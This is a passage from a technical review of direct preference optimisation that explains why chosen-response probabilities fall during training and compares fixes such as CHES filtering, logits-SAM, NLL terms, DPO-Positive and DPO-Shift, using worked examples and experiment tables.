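To test whether language models behave this way, Ren trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two Qwen1.5 models. The training data were 5,000 preference pairs from either UltraFeedback or Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with human preference labels. For 500 of the prompts, Ren tracked the log-probabilities of 14 kinds of response, including rephrasings of the chosen response, answers to other prompts and scrambled text.

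After prolonged DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and nearly everything else that Ren tracked became less likely. Scrambled versions of the chosen responses lost probability much faster during DPO than during earlier supervised fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The model never trained on this scrambled text, which resembled neither response in the pair, so a general downward pressure on probabilities seems the most likely cause.

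Probability did rise for one kind of sequence, which Ren built by taking the model's most likely next token at each position of the chosen response, given the chosen response's actual text up to that point. The sequence may not be fluent, because each token follows the chosen text rather than the previously selected token. The probability of a similar sequence built on a random context also rose, so DPO was concentrating probability on the most likely next tokens even outside the contexts it trained on.

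Ren explains the fall in a chosen response's probability as the sum of three effects. Training on the response itself raises its probability strongly, and the rejected response in its pair lowers it less strongly. The third effect is the squeeze from the rejected responses in all the other pairs, which each contribute little but all favour the same likely tokens. The rise in the top-token sequence's probability fits this account well, but anything else that made the predictions more peaked would also cause it. Ren also links this concentration of probability to a familiar fault in which models repeat the same phrase.

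### How similar tokens can favour an opposite answer

In Razin and colleagues' single-token runs, the chosen token lost probability for every pair they list, but the tokens that gained probability were quite different from pair to pair. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements that the model must agree or disagree with. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen probability, start to lowest | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
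|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | "yes" and variants | None listed |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | "Yes" and variants |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | "yes" and variants | None listed |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "no" and variants | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and variants | None listed |
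| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "sure" and variants | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The size of the fall in probability is a poor measure of the harm. In the fifth row, Llama-3-8B almost stopped writing "Yes", but the responses listed as gaining probability were other spellings of the same answer. In the fourth row, the fall was much smaller for Gemma-2B, but some of the lost probability went to the opposite answer. Razin and colleagues call such a shift catastrophic when the responses that gain probability are much worse than the chosen one, and benign when they are about as good. They found similar results without the initial SFT and with IPO in place of DPO.

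In their explanation, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding vector minus the rejected token's. The more closely any other token's unembedding vector aligns with this direction, the more that token gains in log-probability, apart from a term that is the same for all such tokens.

This can favour an answer opposite to the preferred one, as in an invented example. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, 1). Training that prefers "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state along (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) to the hidden state changes the scores by +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "Yes" gains because "Never" expresses stronger disagreement than "No", so moving away from "Never" also means moving towards agreement.

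If "No" starts at 0.90 and the other two at 0.05 each, they end at about 0.71 for "No", 0.29 for "Yes" and 0.005 for "Never". The margin grows by 2, while the opposite answer becomes nearly six times as likely. These figures count only the movement of the hidden state. The last layer's update raises "No" and lowers "Never", so it works against the fall in "No". Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but Razin and colleagues often found that the difference vector had a large component unrelated to the chosen token.

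### Safety training that lowered refusal rates

The same thing can happen with whole responses. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over answers that complied, and a separate reward model broke ties.

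Gemma and Llama already refused most of the prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. DPO then lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the test prompts. The training data rewarded only refusal, so these drops were not a trade-off against helpfulness.

A pair of refusals is much like a pair in which "No" is preferred to "Never". Training has to separate two responses that mean nearly the same thing, and the difference between them may have little to do with refusing. Pairs in which both responses complied were just as harmful. Training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates, as training on the full dataset had.

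This is strong evidence that a drop in the probability of chosen responses can do damage, but the setting made damage easy to produce and detect. Razin and colleagues do not claim that such damage is typical. They note that DPO has often improved general instruction following, where a drop in probability may well be harmless because many other answers are equally good.

### Filtering out pairs with similar representations

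If similar pairs cause the problem, removing them should help. The CHES score, which compares the summed hidden states of the two responses, identifies these pairs with a single forward pass over the data. To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in each dataset, then ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs around the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles.

On UltraFeedback, the change in chosen log-probability followed the order of the groups exactly, from the largest fall in the highest-scoring group to a rise in the lowest-scoring group. When the researchers instead ranked pairs by the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, or by the similarity of their final hidden states, the chosen responses became more likely on average in almost every group.

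Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response. This follows from the formula if most inner products between hidden states are positive. For example, if every pair of hidden states had the same positive inner product, c, the score would be c × chosen length × (rejected length − chosen length), which is positive whenever the rejected response is longer. To avoid selecting by length, Razin and colleagues filtered with a version of the score that averages over tokens.

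In the refusal experiment, DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Training on the full dataset with an NLL term added to the loss also prevented the drop, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Training on human-labelled responses written by a variety of other models also worked, and the chosen responses became more likely.

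Filtering gave similar results when the researchers kept up to 15% of the pairs, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. They did not test whether such heavy filtering helps in general instruction following, where discarding most of a dataset might do more harm than the lower probability of the chosen responses.

### Fine-tuning on both responses first

If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, making that response more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tried this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO.

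In Ren's account of the experiment, the other tracked responses then fell more slowly during DPO, and the top-token sequence dropped sharply instead of rising when DPO began. The squeezing account predicts both changes. This evidence supports the method as a way to weaken the squeeze, but the other tracked responses still fell, so it doesn't show that the method can make the chosen response rise while the rejected one falls.

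Ren also had ChatGPT and Claude 3 compare the two models' answers after equal amounts of DPO. The figures show how often each judge preferred the model that was trained on both responses before DPO.

| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Before DPO, the extra training on rejected responses made the model slightly worse. After DPO, both judges rated it better than the baseline, though they disagreed considerably about how much. Part of the advantage at four and six epochs may come from the baseline getting worse, since long DPO can harm it.

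The method also complicates the measurement of the rejected response, because SFT makes that response more likely and DPO has to undo the increase before the response becomes less likely than it was at the outset. Ren worries that DPO may not do this reliably. This hardly matters when the two responses differ only a little in quality, but when the rejected response contains dangerous instructions, SFT trains the model to write them. Ren suggests fine-tuning on a range of acceptable alternative responses instead, or removing the sensitive parts first.

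### Curvature and sharpness-aware training

Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, describe squeezing in terms of curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes along a direction. They study the residual, the list of output probabilities minus a list with 1 for the output in question and 0 for the rest. When a step of size s pushes that output down, it multiplies the residual along a direction with curvature λ by about 1 + sλ, so the residual grows fastest where the curvature is highest.

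In the three-output example, the two curvatures are about 0.155 and 0.028. The direction with the larger curvature raises the top output and lowers mainly the chosen one, so fast growth in that direction is the squeezing effect expressed in different coordinates.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an existing training method that can slow this growth. It first moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original weights. For a downward push, with the perturbation's sign set correctly, the growth factor becomes

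1 + s × (λ − r × λ²)

where r is a rescaled version of ρ. Because the correction depends on λ², it is about 31 times as large in the example's more curved direction as in the other. The usual DPO code puts the minus sign for the rejected response inside the loss, so a positive ρ has the right sign for both responses.

Ordinary SAM nearly doubles the computation in a training step. Luo and colleagues use logits-SAM, a variant that perturbs only the output layer and added 2 to 3% to the training time of Pythia-2.8B. They tracked log-probabilities for GPT-2 on WebGPT Comparisons, a set of paired answers to questions, and for Pythia-2.8B on TL;DR. In both, SAM increased the probability of the chosen responses and kept the most likely responses from gaining probability, but it also made the probability of the rejected responses fall more slowly.

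The quality gains were mostly modest. With Pythia-2.8B, logits-SAM raised DPO's win rate against the SFT model from 70.5% to 72.3% on Anthropic-HH and from 84.2% to 89.6% on TL;DR. With Mistral-7B, it raised DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, from 19.0% to 23.1%. These results used a tuned ρ, and with a poorly chosen value logits-SAM can do worse than plain DPO. On TL;DR, the win rate against the chosen summaries was 34.8% for plain DPO, 36.6% at ρ = 0.0001 and 29.9% at ρ = 0.001.

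Luo and colleagues also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma-2B-IT and combined SAM with CHES filtering of half the pairs.

| Training | Refusals on training prompts | Refusals on test prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 72.3% |
| DPO | 77.0% | 70.8% |
| DPO with logits-SAM | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| DPO with CHES filtering | 84.6% | 78.5% |
| DPO with both | 93.2% | 87.7% |

The combination looks promising because it did much better than either method alone, but this test was much easier than the original. Plain DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts by 3.5 percentage points here, compared with almost 26 for the same model in Razin and colleagues' run. The milder training may also be why keeping half the pairs was enough. The test percentages match counts out of 65 prompts, so the difference between DPO and DPO with logits-SAM would be only three prompts.

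The theory also has a gap, because it treats the upward and downward pushes separately in a model with fixed hidden states. In that model, an equal upward push in the same context already cancels the squeeze. The experiments therefore support SAM better than the derivation does. They do not show that SAM works by the proposed mechanism, since perturbing the output layer also changes the gradients that reach the rest of the network.

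### Where the explanations agree and where they differ

For long responses, the squeezing and embedding accounts have more in common than one would expect from the dispute. In Razin and colleagues' formula, each pair of a chosen and a rejected token contributes the inner product of their hidden states times a coefficient. If the tokens differ, the coefficient is the overlap between the two next-token distributions, minus each token's probability in the other's context. With the probabilities from the three-output example in both contexts, the coefficient is 0.817 − 0.08 − 0.02, or about 0.72. The downward push alone lowers the chosen log-probability by the same amount, to first order.

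The embedding account therefore includes squeezing as one cause of the fall, and the similarity of the hidden states determines how strongly it affects the chosen response. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive, as one would expect if both contexts favour the same likely tokens.

The accounts differ when the chosen output is already the most likely one, because squeezing should then raise its probability. In all six single-token cases above, the chosen token's probability fell even though it started at an average of at least 0.65, which a moving hidden state can explain but squeezing cannot.

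The two accounts also differ about on-policy data. Ren expects less trouble when the rejected response is likely, while the embedding account predicts trouble whenever the two responses have similar representations, wherever they came from. In the refusal experiment, training on the models' own responses caused the large drop, and training on other models' responses did not. This favours the embedding account, but most of the on-policy pairs contained two refusals, so the two sets of pairs differed in more than the source of their responses.

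Ren attributes much of the fall in the probability of chosen responses to the accumulated squeeze from other pairs. For one-token responses, Razin and colleagues' formula contains no such squeeze, because both responses in each pair share a context. A second pair can still lower the probability of the first pair's chosen token if the second pair's chosen token is more likely than its rejected token in the first pair's context, or if its rejected token is the first pair's chosen token. Long responses allow both kinds of interference, and the existing experiments don't separate them. A cleaner test would vary the initial probability of the rejected responses while keeping their CHES scores fixed, then vary the scores while keeping the initial probability fixed.

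## Adding a term that holds up the chosen response

The most direct way to keep the chosen response from becoming less likely is to add a loss term that depends on its probability. Researchers have mainly used two such terms. An NLL term pushes up the chosen response's log-probability at every step, while DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less likely under the trained model than under the reference model. Both terms raise d_w relative to d_l, which also makes the rejected response harder to push down.

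### The NLL term in three losses

The negative log-likelihood of a response is minus its log-probability. With a weight λ on this term, the DPO+NLL loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β × margin) − λ × chosen log-probability

The added term has a constant slope, so d_w becomes β × σ(−β × margin) + λ. The rejected response doesn't appear in it, so d_l stays at β × σ(−β × margin), and the ratio is

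d_w/d_l = 1 + λ / (β × σ(−β × margin))

Tuning β in plain DPO cannot have this effect. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that β only scales the gradient of each training example, while the NLL term changes its direction.

CPO (Contrastive Preference Optimization) uses the same NLL term but has no reference model, so the raw difference D between the two log-probabilities replaces the margin. Unlike the margin, which always starts at zero, D can start almost anywhere, because log-probabilities depend heavily on length. The same λ can therefore have very different effects on different pairs. At β = 0.1 and λ = 0.025, the ratio is 1.25 if the chosen response's log-probability starts 50 below the rejected one's, and about 38 if it starts 50 above.

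SLiC-HF (Sequence Likelihood Calibration with Human Feedback) replaces the sigmoid with a cut-off γ:

loss = max(0, γ − D) − λ × chosen log-probability

The ratio is 1 + λ until D passes γ, and then only the NLL term is left.

Published weights for these terms are hard to compare. A weight of 1 gives SLiC-HF a ratio of 2 below the cut-off, but gives DPO+NLL at β = 0.1 a ratio of 21 at the start of training. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* also uses a weight of 1 with β = 0.1, but divides the NLL term by the number of tokens in the response. For a 100-token response, this amounts to λ = 0.01 and a starting ratio of 1.2.

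The recipe is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends DPO with an NLL term for training models to reason, and gives both losses a weight of 1.0 in TRL, a software library for preference training. The strength of the NLL term at that weight depends on whether the code sums the loss over the tokens or averages it.

### Why a fixed weight does not stay balanced

In the worked example, the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, so the disentanglement band runs from 1.2 to 1.875. With β = 0.1, the sigmoid factor starts at 0.5 and d_l at 0.05. An NLL weight of 0.025 raises d_w to 0.075. The ratio of d_w to d_l is then 1.5, at the centre of the band, so the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.

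A weight of 1 gives a ratio of 21. Per unit of learning rate, the chosen log-probability rises by 0.99 and the rejected one by 1.15, so the margin shrinks from the first step even though the total loss improves.

The smaller weight doesn't stay balanced either. As the margin grows, the sigmoid factor shrinks, which makes d_l smaller, while λ stays the same. The table shows the changes for the weight of 0.025 with the gradients held fixed, in thousandths per unit of learning rate.

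| Margin | Sigmoid factor | d_w/d_l | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.5 | +15 | −22.5 |
| 9.2 | 0.29 | 1.875 (upper edge) | +19 | 0 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 3.5 | +23 | +19.5 |
| 27.7 | 0.06 | 5.25 | +24 | +24 |

The rejected response falls until the margin reaches about 9 and then starts to rise. At a margin of about 28 the two responses rise at the same rate and the margin stops growing.

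A different constant wouldn't solve this, because every weight that works at the start is too large later. At the start, any weight from 0.01 to about 0.044 puts the ratio inside the band, but when the sigmoid factor has fallen to 0.1, the weight has to be between 0.002 and about 0.009. Cho and colleagues make the same objection from the gradient alone, pointing out that at β = 0.1 and a weight of 1, the NLL part of the push on the chosen response is always at least ten times as large as the DPO part.

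A real run may do better than the table because the band also moves. As the rejected response becomes less likely, its gradient tends to grow, which raises both edges of the band. The ratio could stay within the band for a while as both rise, but nothing in the loss ensures this. In the CPO runs that Chen and colleagues measured, the ratio often reached or passed the upper edge and both responses became more likely, which suggests that the ratio can rise faster than the band.

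In SLiC-HF, the ratio jumps at the cut-off instead of drifting gradually. With λ = 0.5, the ratio in the example is a suitable 1.5 until D reaches γ. After that, only the NLL term is active, and it raises the rejected log-probability by 1.2 for every 1 it adds to the chosen log-probability. This shrinks D back below γ, which switches the preference part on again. If D stays around γ in this way, both log-probabilities keep rising at the same average rate.

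### A penalty that acts only below the reference level

DPO-Positive, often shortened to DPOP, comes from Pal and colleagues' 2024 paper *Smaug*. With μ for the strength of its penalty, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × (margin − μ × max(0, −chosen log-ratio)))

The penalty is zero, and the loss is the same as DPO's, while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference model. Below that level, d_w becomes (1 + μ) times d_l. Because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, its effect fades with the rest of the preference loss as the margin grows, so the ratio of d_w to d_l stays constant.

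The penalty also increases the sigmoid factor. For a pair whose responses have both lost probability, with a log-ratio of −5 for the chosen response and −15 for the rejected one, DPO at β = 0.1 has a loss of 0.313 and a sigmoid factor of 0.27. Adding the penalty with μ = 5 raises the loss to 1.70 and the factor to 0.82. The downward push on the rejected response is then about three times as strong as under DPO, and the upward push on the chosen response is about 18 times as strong.

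In the worked example, DPO-Positive switches between two ratios that are both outside the band. Above the reference level the ratio is 1, so the chosen log-probability falls by 0.20 per step and the rejected one by 1.05. Below it, with μ = 5, the ratio is 6, so the chosen log-probability rises by 4.80 per step and the rejected one by 4.95. One step taken below the reference level therefore cancels the fall in the chosen log-probability over 24 steps above it. Over those 25 steps, the rejected log-probability falls by an average of 0.81 per step.

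This is exactly the movement at the lower edge of the band. The switching reaches that edge without any need to measure the gradients, provided that the edge lies between 1 and 1 + μ. By this idealised calculation, which assumes small steps on a single pair, the penalty should stop the chosen response from falling and let the rejected one fall, without making the chosen response much more likely than it was. It does not prevent a joint rise, because the penalty is zero whenever the chosen response is above its reference level.

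Cho and colleagues object that a model can still reach the lowest loss without making the chosen response likely. A sufficiently unlikely rejected response can offset any penalty. In DPO, a fall of 1 in the rejected log-probability offsets a fall of 1 in the chosen one. In DPO-Positive with μ = 5, the rejected log-probability must fall by 6 to offset a fall of 1 in the chosen log-probability below its reference level.

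Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.4 for the chosen response and 0.1 for the rejected one. DPO gives a lower loss when these fall to 0.04 and one in a million than when they move to 0.9 and 0.01, which is a better outcome. DPO-Positive with μ = 5 reverses this order, giving the worse outcome a loss of 0.82 and the better one 0.55. But if the rejected probability falls to one in a billion while the chosen one stays at 0.04, the loss drops to 0.49, again lower than for the better outcome. That is a fall of about 18 in the rejected response's log-probability from its reference value, which is not much for a response of several hundred tokens.

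The objection is correct about the minimum of the loss, but it matters less during training. While the chosen response is below its reference level, each step gives raising it 1 + μ times the weight of lowering the rejected one. Training would get stuck with an unlikely chosen response only if the rejected log-probability fell fast enough to saturate the sigmoid before the chosen one recovered, or if the rejected gradient were so much longer than the chosen one that the lower edge of the band exceeded 1 + μ.

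### The first experiments

Yuan and colleagues report that Pal and colleagues introduced the penalty after seeing DPO lower the chosen log-probability on datasets whose pairs have a small edit distance, meaning a few changes turn one response into the other. This fits the mechanism in which a long shared ending loses probability in both responses. Yuan and colleagues' account covers only the chosen response, although the same mechanism would make the rejected one fall further.

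The evidence on the NLL term from the same year is fuller. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* used Llama-2-70B-Chat, a strong open model at that time, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems. Solutions with the right final answer became chosen responses and solutions with a wrong one became rejected responses, up to ten pairs per problem. This gave 55,000 to 60,000 pairs for a round of training. (For problems where the model might find no correct solution, the researchers added the human-written one.)

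The table gives accuracy on the test problems after one round. The original model scored 55.6%.

| Training | Accuracy | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 61.8% | Fell | Fell further |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | Fell, more clearly | Fell further |
| SFT on the chosen solutions only | 65.2% | Rose | Rose, staying close to the chosen one |
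| DPO with the NLL term | 73.1% | Rose | Fell |

The paper states that the margin kept growing in the two DPO runs while the chosen log-probability fell, so the rejected log-probability must have fallen too.

The SFT run isolates the coupling between the chosen and rejected responses. Its loss does not include the rejected solutions, yet they became more likely because they resemble the chosen ones. When the researchers trained on human-written solutions instead, the log-probabilities of the model's own correct and incorrect solutions again stayed close together, and those of the correct solutions barely rose.

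Running SFT before DPO did not replace the NLL term. DPO with the term reached 73.1% with or without SFT first, while plain DPO stayed near 60% in both cases. The probability of chosen solutions seems to need support during preference training itself, when lowering the probability of rejected solutions can lower it too.

It is less clear that accuracy rose because the two log-probabilities moved in opposite directions. SFT on the chosen solutions added 9.6 points to the original model's score and DPO added 6.2. The sum, 15.8, is close to the 17.5 points that the combined loss added. So the combined loss may have done well largely because it teaches the model both to imitate correct solutions and to avoid incorrect ones.

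The division by length probably helps explain why the rejected solutions fell here. The researchers tried weights of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 and kept 1. With that weight and a solution of 100 tokens, the ratio rises from 1.2 at the start to only 2 when the sigmoid factor reaches 0.1. Without the division, it would rise from 21 to 101.

In their TL;DR comparison, Yuan and colleagues used an NLL weight of 1 for CPO and SLiC-HF and a penalty strength of 50 for DPO-Positive. At that strength, when the chosen response is below its reference level, the gradient weights its log-probability 51 times as heavily as the rejected response's, or 501 times if β multiplies only the margin, as in their table of losses. A penalty this strong can push the chosen response's log-probability well past its reference level in one correction, which may be why it rose in those runs.

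### Weights from 0.01 to 10

The effect of the NLL term depends on its weight. Cho and colleagues plotted the DPO+NLL loss on the same map of chosen and rejected probabilities for weights of 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10. At 0.01 and 0.1, the loss had the same problem as in DPO, falling mainly towards a lower rejected probability. At 1, it fell in the intended direction, towards a likely chosen response and an unlikely rejected one. At 10, the NLL term dominated, and the loss strongly favoured moving far from the reference probabilities.

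This analysis treats the loss as a function of two probabilities, with no model or training. For a single preference pair, any positive weight puts the minimum loss at a chosen probability of 1 and a rejected probability of 0. The weight affects how strongly the loss slopes towards that minimum elsewhere. At a weight of 0.01, a chosen probability of 0.04 with a rejected probability of one in a million still gives a lower loss than 0.9 with 0.01 (0.37 against 0.55). At a weight of 0.1, the second combination has the lower loss (0.56 against 0.66), so even this weight helps.

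The map also leaves out gradient entanglement, so a weight of 1 looks right on the map but far too large in the worked example.

Cho and colleagues trained the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen language model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 640 pairs, with β = 0.1, an NLL weight of 1 and a DPO-Positive strength of 5. The last column is the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Loss | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | KL divergence |
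|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Fell | Fell further | 372 |
| DPO+NLL | Rose, towards a probability of 100% | Fell, towards 0% | 347 |
| DPO-Positive | Rose by less | Fell by less | 240 |

Both additions raised the chosen responses and lowered the rejected ones on these pairs. For DPO+NLL, this contradicts the worked example's prediction for an NLL weight of 1 without division by length. One possible reason is that the code, which builds on TRL, averages the NLL over tokens. The paper's formula does not divide by length, and the description of the experiment does not make clear which version was used.

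Memorisation is another possible explanation. After 100 epochs the model had nearly memorised the chosen responses, and the gradient of a nearly certain response is close to zero. If the chosen gradient in the example shrank from 1 to 0.06 while everything else stayed the same, the band would run from 20 to about 31 and would include a ratio of 21. A large weight could then fall inside the band, but only after it had made the chosen responses almost certain.

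That kind of success isn't worth much, since none of the three models solved X² + 3 = 12. The DPO+NLL model wrote an endless chain of meaningless fractions, and the DPO model repeated one equation over and over. The DPO-Positive model laid out orderly steps but arrived at 0.8 instead of 3 or −3. Cho and colleagues describe DPO-Positive as staying close to the reference model. It did stay closer than the other two, but a divergence of 240 is still very large for a method meant to make small adjustments.

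They also built a toy task with four prompts and four possible responses to each, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. DPO+NLL raised the chosen responses and lowered the rejected ones. DPO-Positive lowered the rejected responses but hardly raised the chosen ones, and for one prompt the chosen probability stayed almost exactly at its reference value, as one would expect at the lower edge of the band. DPO-Positive also moved some of the rejected responses' probability to responses outside the training data, so a floor under the chosen response does not prevent this shift.

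The choice between the two added terms made little difference under more ordinary training, with at most three epochs on the full datasets. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, DPO-Positive scored slightly higher than DPO+NLL with the 0.5-billion-parameter model (26.5 against 26.0) and slightly lower with the 7-billion-parameter model (72.5 against 73.5). Each score comes from a single run, and the paper does not report log-probabilities for these runs.

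### The NLL term as a guard against over-optimisation

Liu and colleagues defend the NLL term for a different reason. They are concerned about over-optimisation, in which a model learns to score well on an imperfect estimate of what people want but gets worse by people's actual standards. An estimate based on a limited set of comparisons is least reliable for responses unlike those in the data, and a model trained to score highly can end up writing such responses.

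Their remedy is to train against the most pessimistic reward that still fits the data. For any model, an imagined adversary picks a reward function that fits the recorded preferences well but gives that model's own responses a low score. Training seeks the model that does best against this adversary. Favouring responses that the data give little information about is risky for the model, because the adversary can give them low rewards.

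This sounds impractical, but it reduces to a familiar loss. Suppose the adversary's penalty is the best value that any model could reach under a given reward, minus the average reward of some baseline responses. In the derivation of DPO, the reward of a response equals β × log-ratio + β × log Z, and the best value that a model can reach, after the KL penalty, is β × log Z. The unknown Z cancels in the subtraction:

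penalty = −β × average log-ratio of the baseline responses

Apart from a constant, this is an NLL term on the baseline responses. If the baseline is the set of chosen responses, the full loss is DPO+NLL.

For the theoretical version of the method, Liu and colleagues compare the trained model with any model whose responses the data cover well. They prove that the trained model's shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference comparisons. The guarantee covers only the quality of the final model, not whether the rejected response becomes less likely at each step, and it assumes that training finds the best solution. The problem of a fixed weight therefore remains.

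They illustrate the idea with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only training pair prefers a to b. Since DPO reaches its lowest loss as soon as b has probability zero, it could end with a and c at 0.5 each, even though c is the worst response. With the NLL term, the only solution assigns probability 1 to a.

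The example also shows a drawback of this caution. The training data contain no information about c, so the result would be the same even if c were the best response. Pessimism is therefore sensible only when the chosen responses are better than most of what the model might write instead. The theory allows other baselines, and Liu and colleagues mention the initial model's own responses as an option. An NLL term on those responses would keep the model near the reference, which might address Cho and colleagues' complaint about drift, but it would no longer hold up the chosen response in particular.

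Liu and colleagues added the term to the training of two open chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma. They report better results than DPO on the chat benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, and a much smaller fall in the probability of the chosen responses. That probability still fell, so the term weakened the joint movement here without reversing it. Their main comparison of DPO with the new loss tracks only the chosen responses, so it doesn't show how strongly the new loss still pushed down the rejected ones.

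## Weakening or bounding the push against the rejected response

Pushing less hard against the rejected response can also keep the chosen one from becoming less likely. To first order, halving d_l has the same effect as doubling d_w on whether each response becomes more or less likely.

Four recent losses reduce d_l in different ways. DPO-Shift multiplies it by the same factor for every pair. Bounded DPO and Gate-DPO shrink it as the rejected response becomes less likely, and SLIME adds an upward push on rejected tokens that have become improbable. All four suppress the rejected response less, and their developers disagree about whether that is a drawback.

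### One factor for every pair

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected log-ratio by a factor f, normally between 0 and 1:

loss = −log σ(β × (chosen log-ratio − f × rejected log-ratio))

Setting d_l to f × d_w keeps the ratio d_w/d_l at 1/f throughout training. The table applies this to the worked example, where the gradients have lengths 1 and 1.5 and a cosine of 0.8, with d_w now fixed at 1.

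| f | d_w/d_l | Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | 1 | −0.20 | −1.05 | +0.85 |
| 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.14 | −0.94 | +0.80 |
| 0.83 | 1.2 (lower edge) | 0 | −0.68 | +0.68 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 (centre) | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.50 |
| 0.53 | 1.875 (upper edge) | +0.36 | 0 | +0.36 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.40 | +0.08 | +0.33 |

Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about this trade-off. It compares one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO from the same weights. In the notation used for gradient entanglement, the differences are

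extra change in chosen log-probability = (1 − f) × C × g_w·g_l

extra change in margin = (1 − f) × C × (g_w·g_l − g_l·g_l)

The paper states the second result for a smoothed count of pairs with a positive margin, which has the same sign for a single pair. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the first quantity is positive, so the chosen response ends up more likely than under DPO. The second is usually negative. Subtracting it from the first gives the extra change in the rejected log-probability, (1 − f) × C × g_l·g_l, which is never negative. To first order, lowering f therefore always weakens the suppression of the rejected response, regardless of its effect on the chosen one. The comparison is exact only while both losses have the same sigmoid factor, as they do at the start of training.

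On the UltraFeedback test set, using Llama 3-8B after SFT, the inner product g_w·g_l was positive for 71.4% of pairs, and the margin term was negative for 81.7%. In the other 18.3%, g_w·g_l exceeded the squared length of g_l, which is the condition for DPO to raise both responses. For those pairs, a smaller f makes the joint rise worse.

The factor also changes which outcomes the loss prefers. DPO is indifferent when both log-ratios shift by the same amount k, but in DPO-Shift such a shift changes the weighted margin by (1 − f) × k. With f = 0.75 and β = 0.1, the three patterns that all had a DPO loss of 0.313 now have different losses:

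| Pattern | Chosen change | Rejected change | Loss at f = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated movement | +2 | −8 | 0.371 |
| Joint fall | −5 | −15 | 0.429 |
| Joint rise | +15 | +5 | 0.281 |

DPO scores all three cases equally. DPO-Shift scores lowering both responses worst, as intended, but it scores raising both best.

When Yang and colleagues tried f = 1.05 on Llama 3-8B, the model soon produced unreadable text. This may be because, with f above 1, the loss falls when both log-ratios fall together, and the log-probability of a long response can fall a long way. At f = 1.05, if both log-ratios fall by 200, the weighted margin grows by 10. The theorem suggests that f above 1 could help both responses in pairs whose gradients point in opposing directions. Yang and colleagues propose choosing f separately for each pair, but leave this to future work.

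### The trade-off in DPO-Shift's experiments

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B for one epoch on UltraFeedback or Capybara, a smaller preference dataset. They tried fixed values of f from 0.5 to 0.99, and schedules in which f rose to 1 or fell from 1 during training. For each run, they plotted the distributions of both log-probabilities on test pairs and the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin.

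As f increased towards 1, the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell, and reward accuracy rose. Small values of f kept the chosen responses likely but separated them poorly from the rejected ones. Values of 0.9 and 0.95 looked like the best compromise, with chosen responses more likely than under DPO and almost the same accuracy. Decreasing f from 1 to 0.75 gave a better balance than holding it at 0.75.

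Even f = 0.99 visibly raised the chosen distribution. Small differences must have accumulated over the run, because in the worked example a single step at this setting would only shrink the fall in the chosen log-probability from 0.20 to 0.19.

At f = 0.95, perplexity (e raised to minus the average log-probability per token) on the chosen test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. That is a difference in log-probability of about 1.45 per token, or 145 for a response of 100 tokens. This comparison shows that the chosen response falls less than it does under DPO, but not that it rises above its level in the reference model. The rejected distribution also moved up along with the chosen one.

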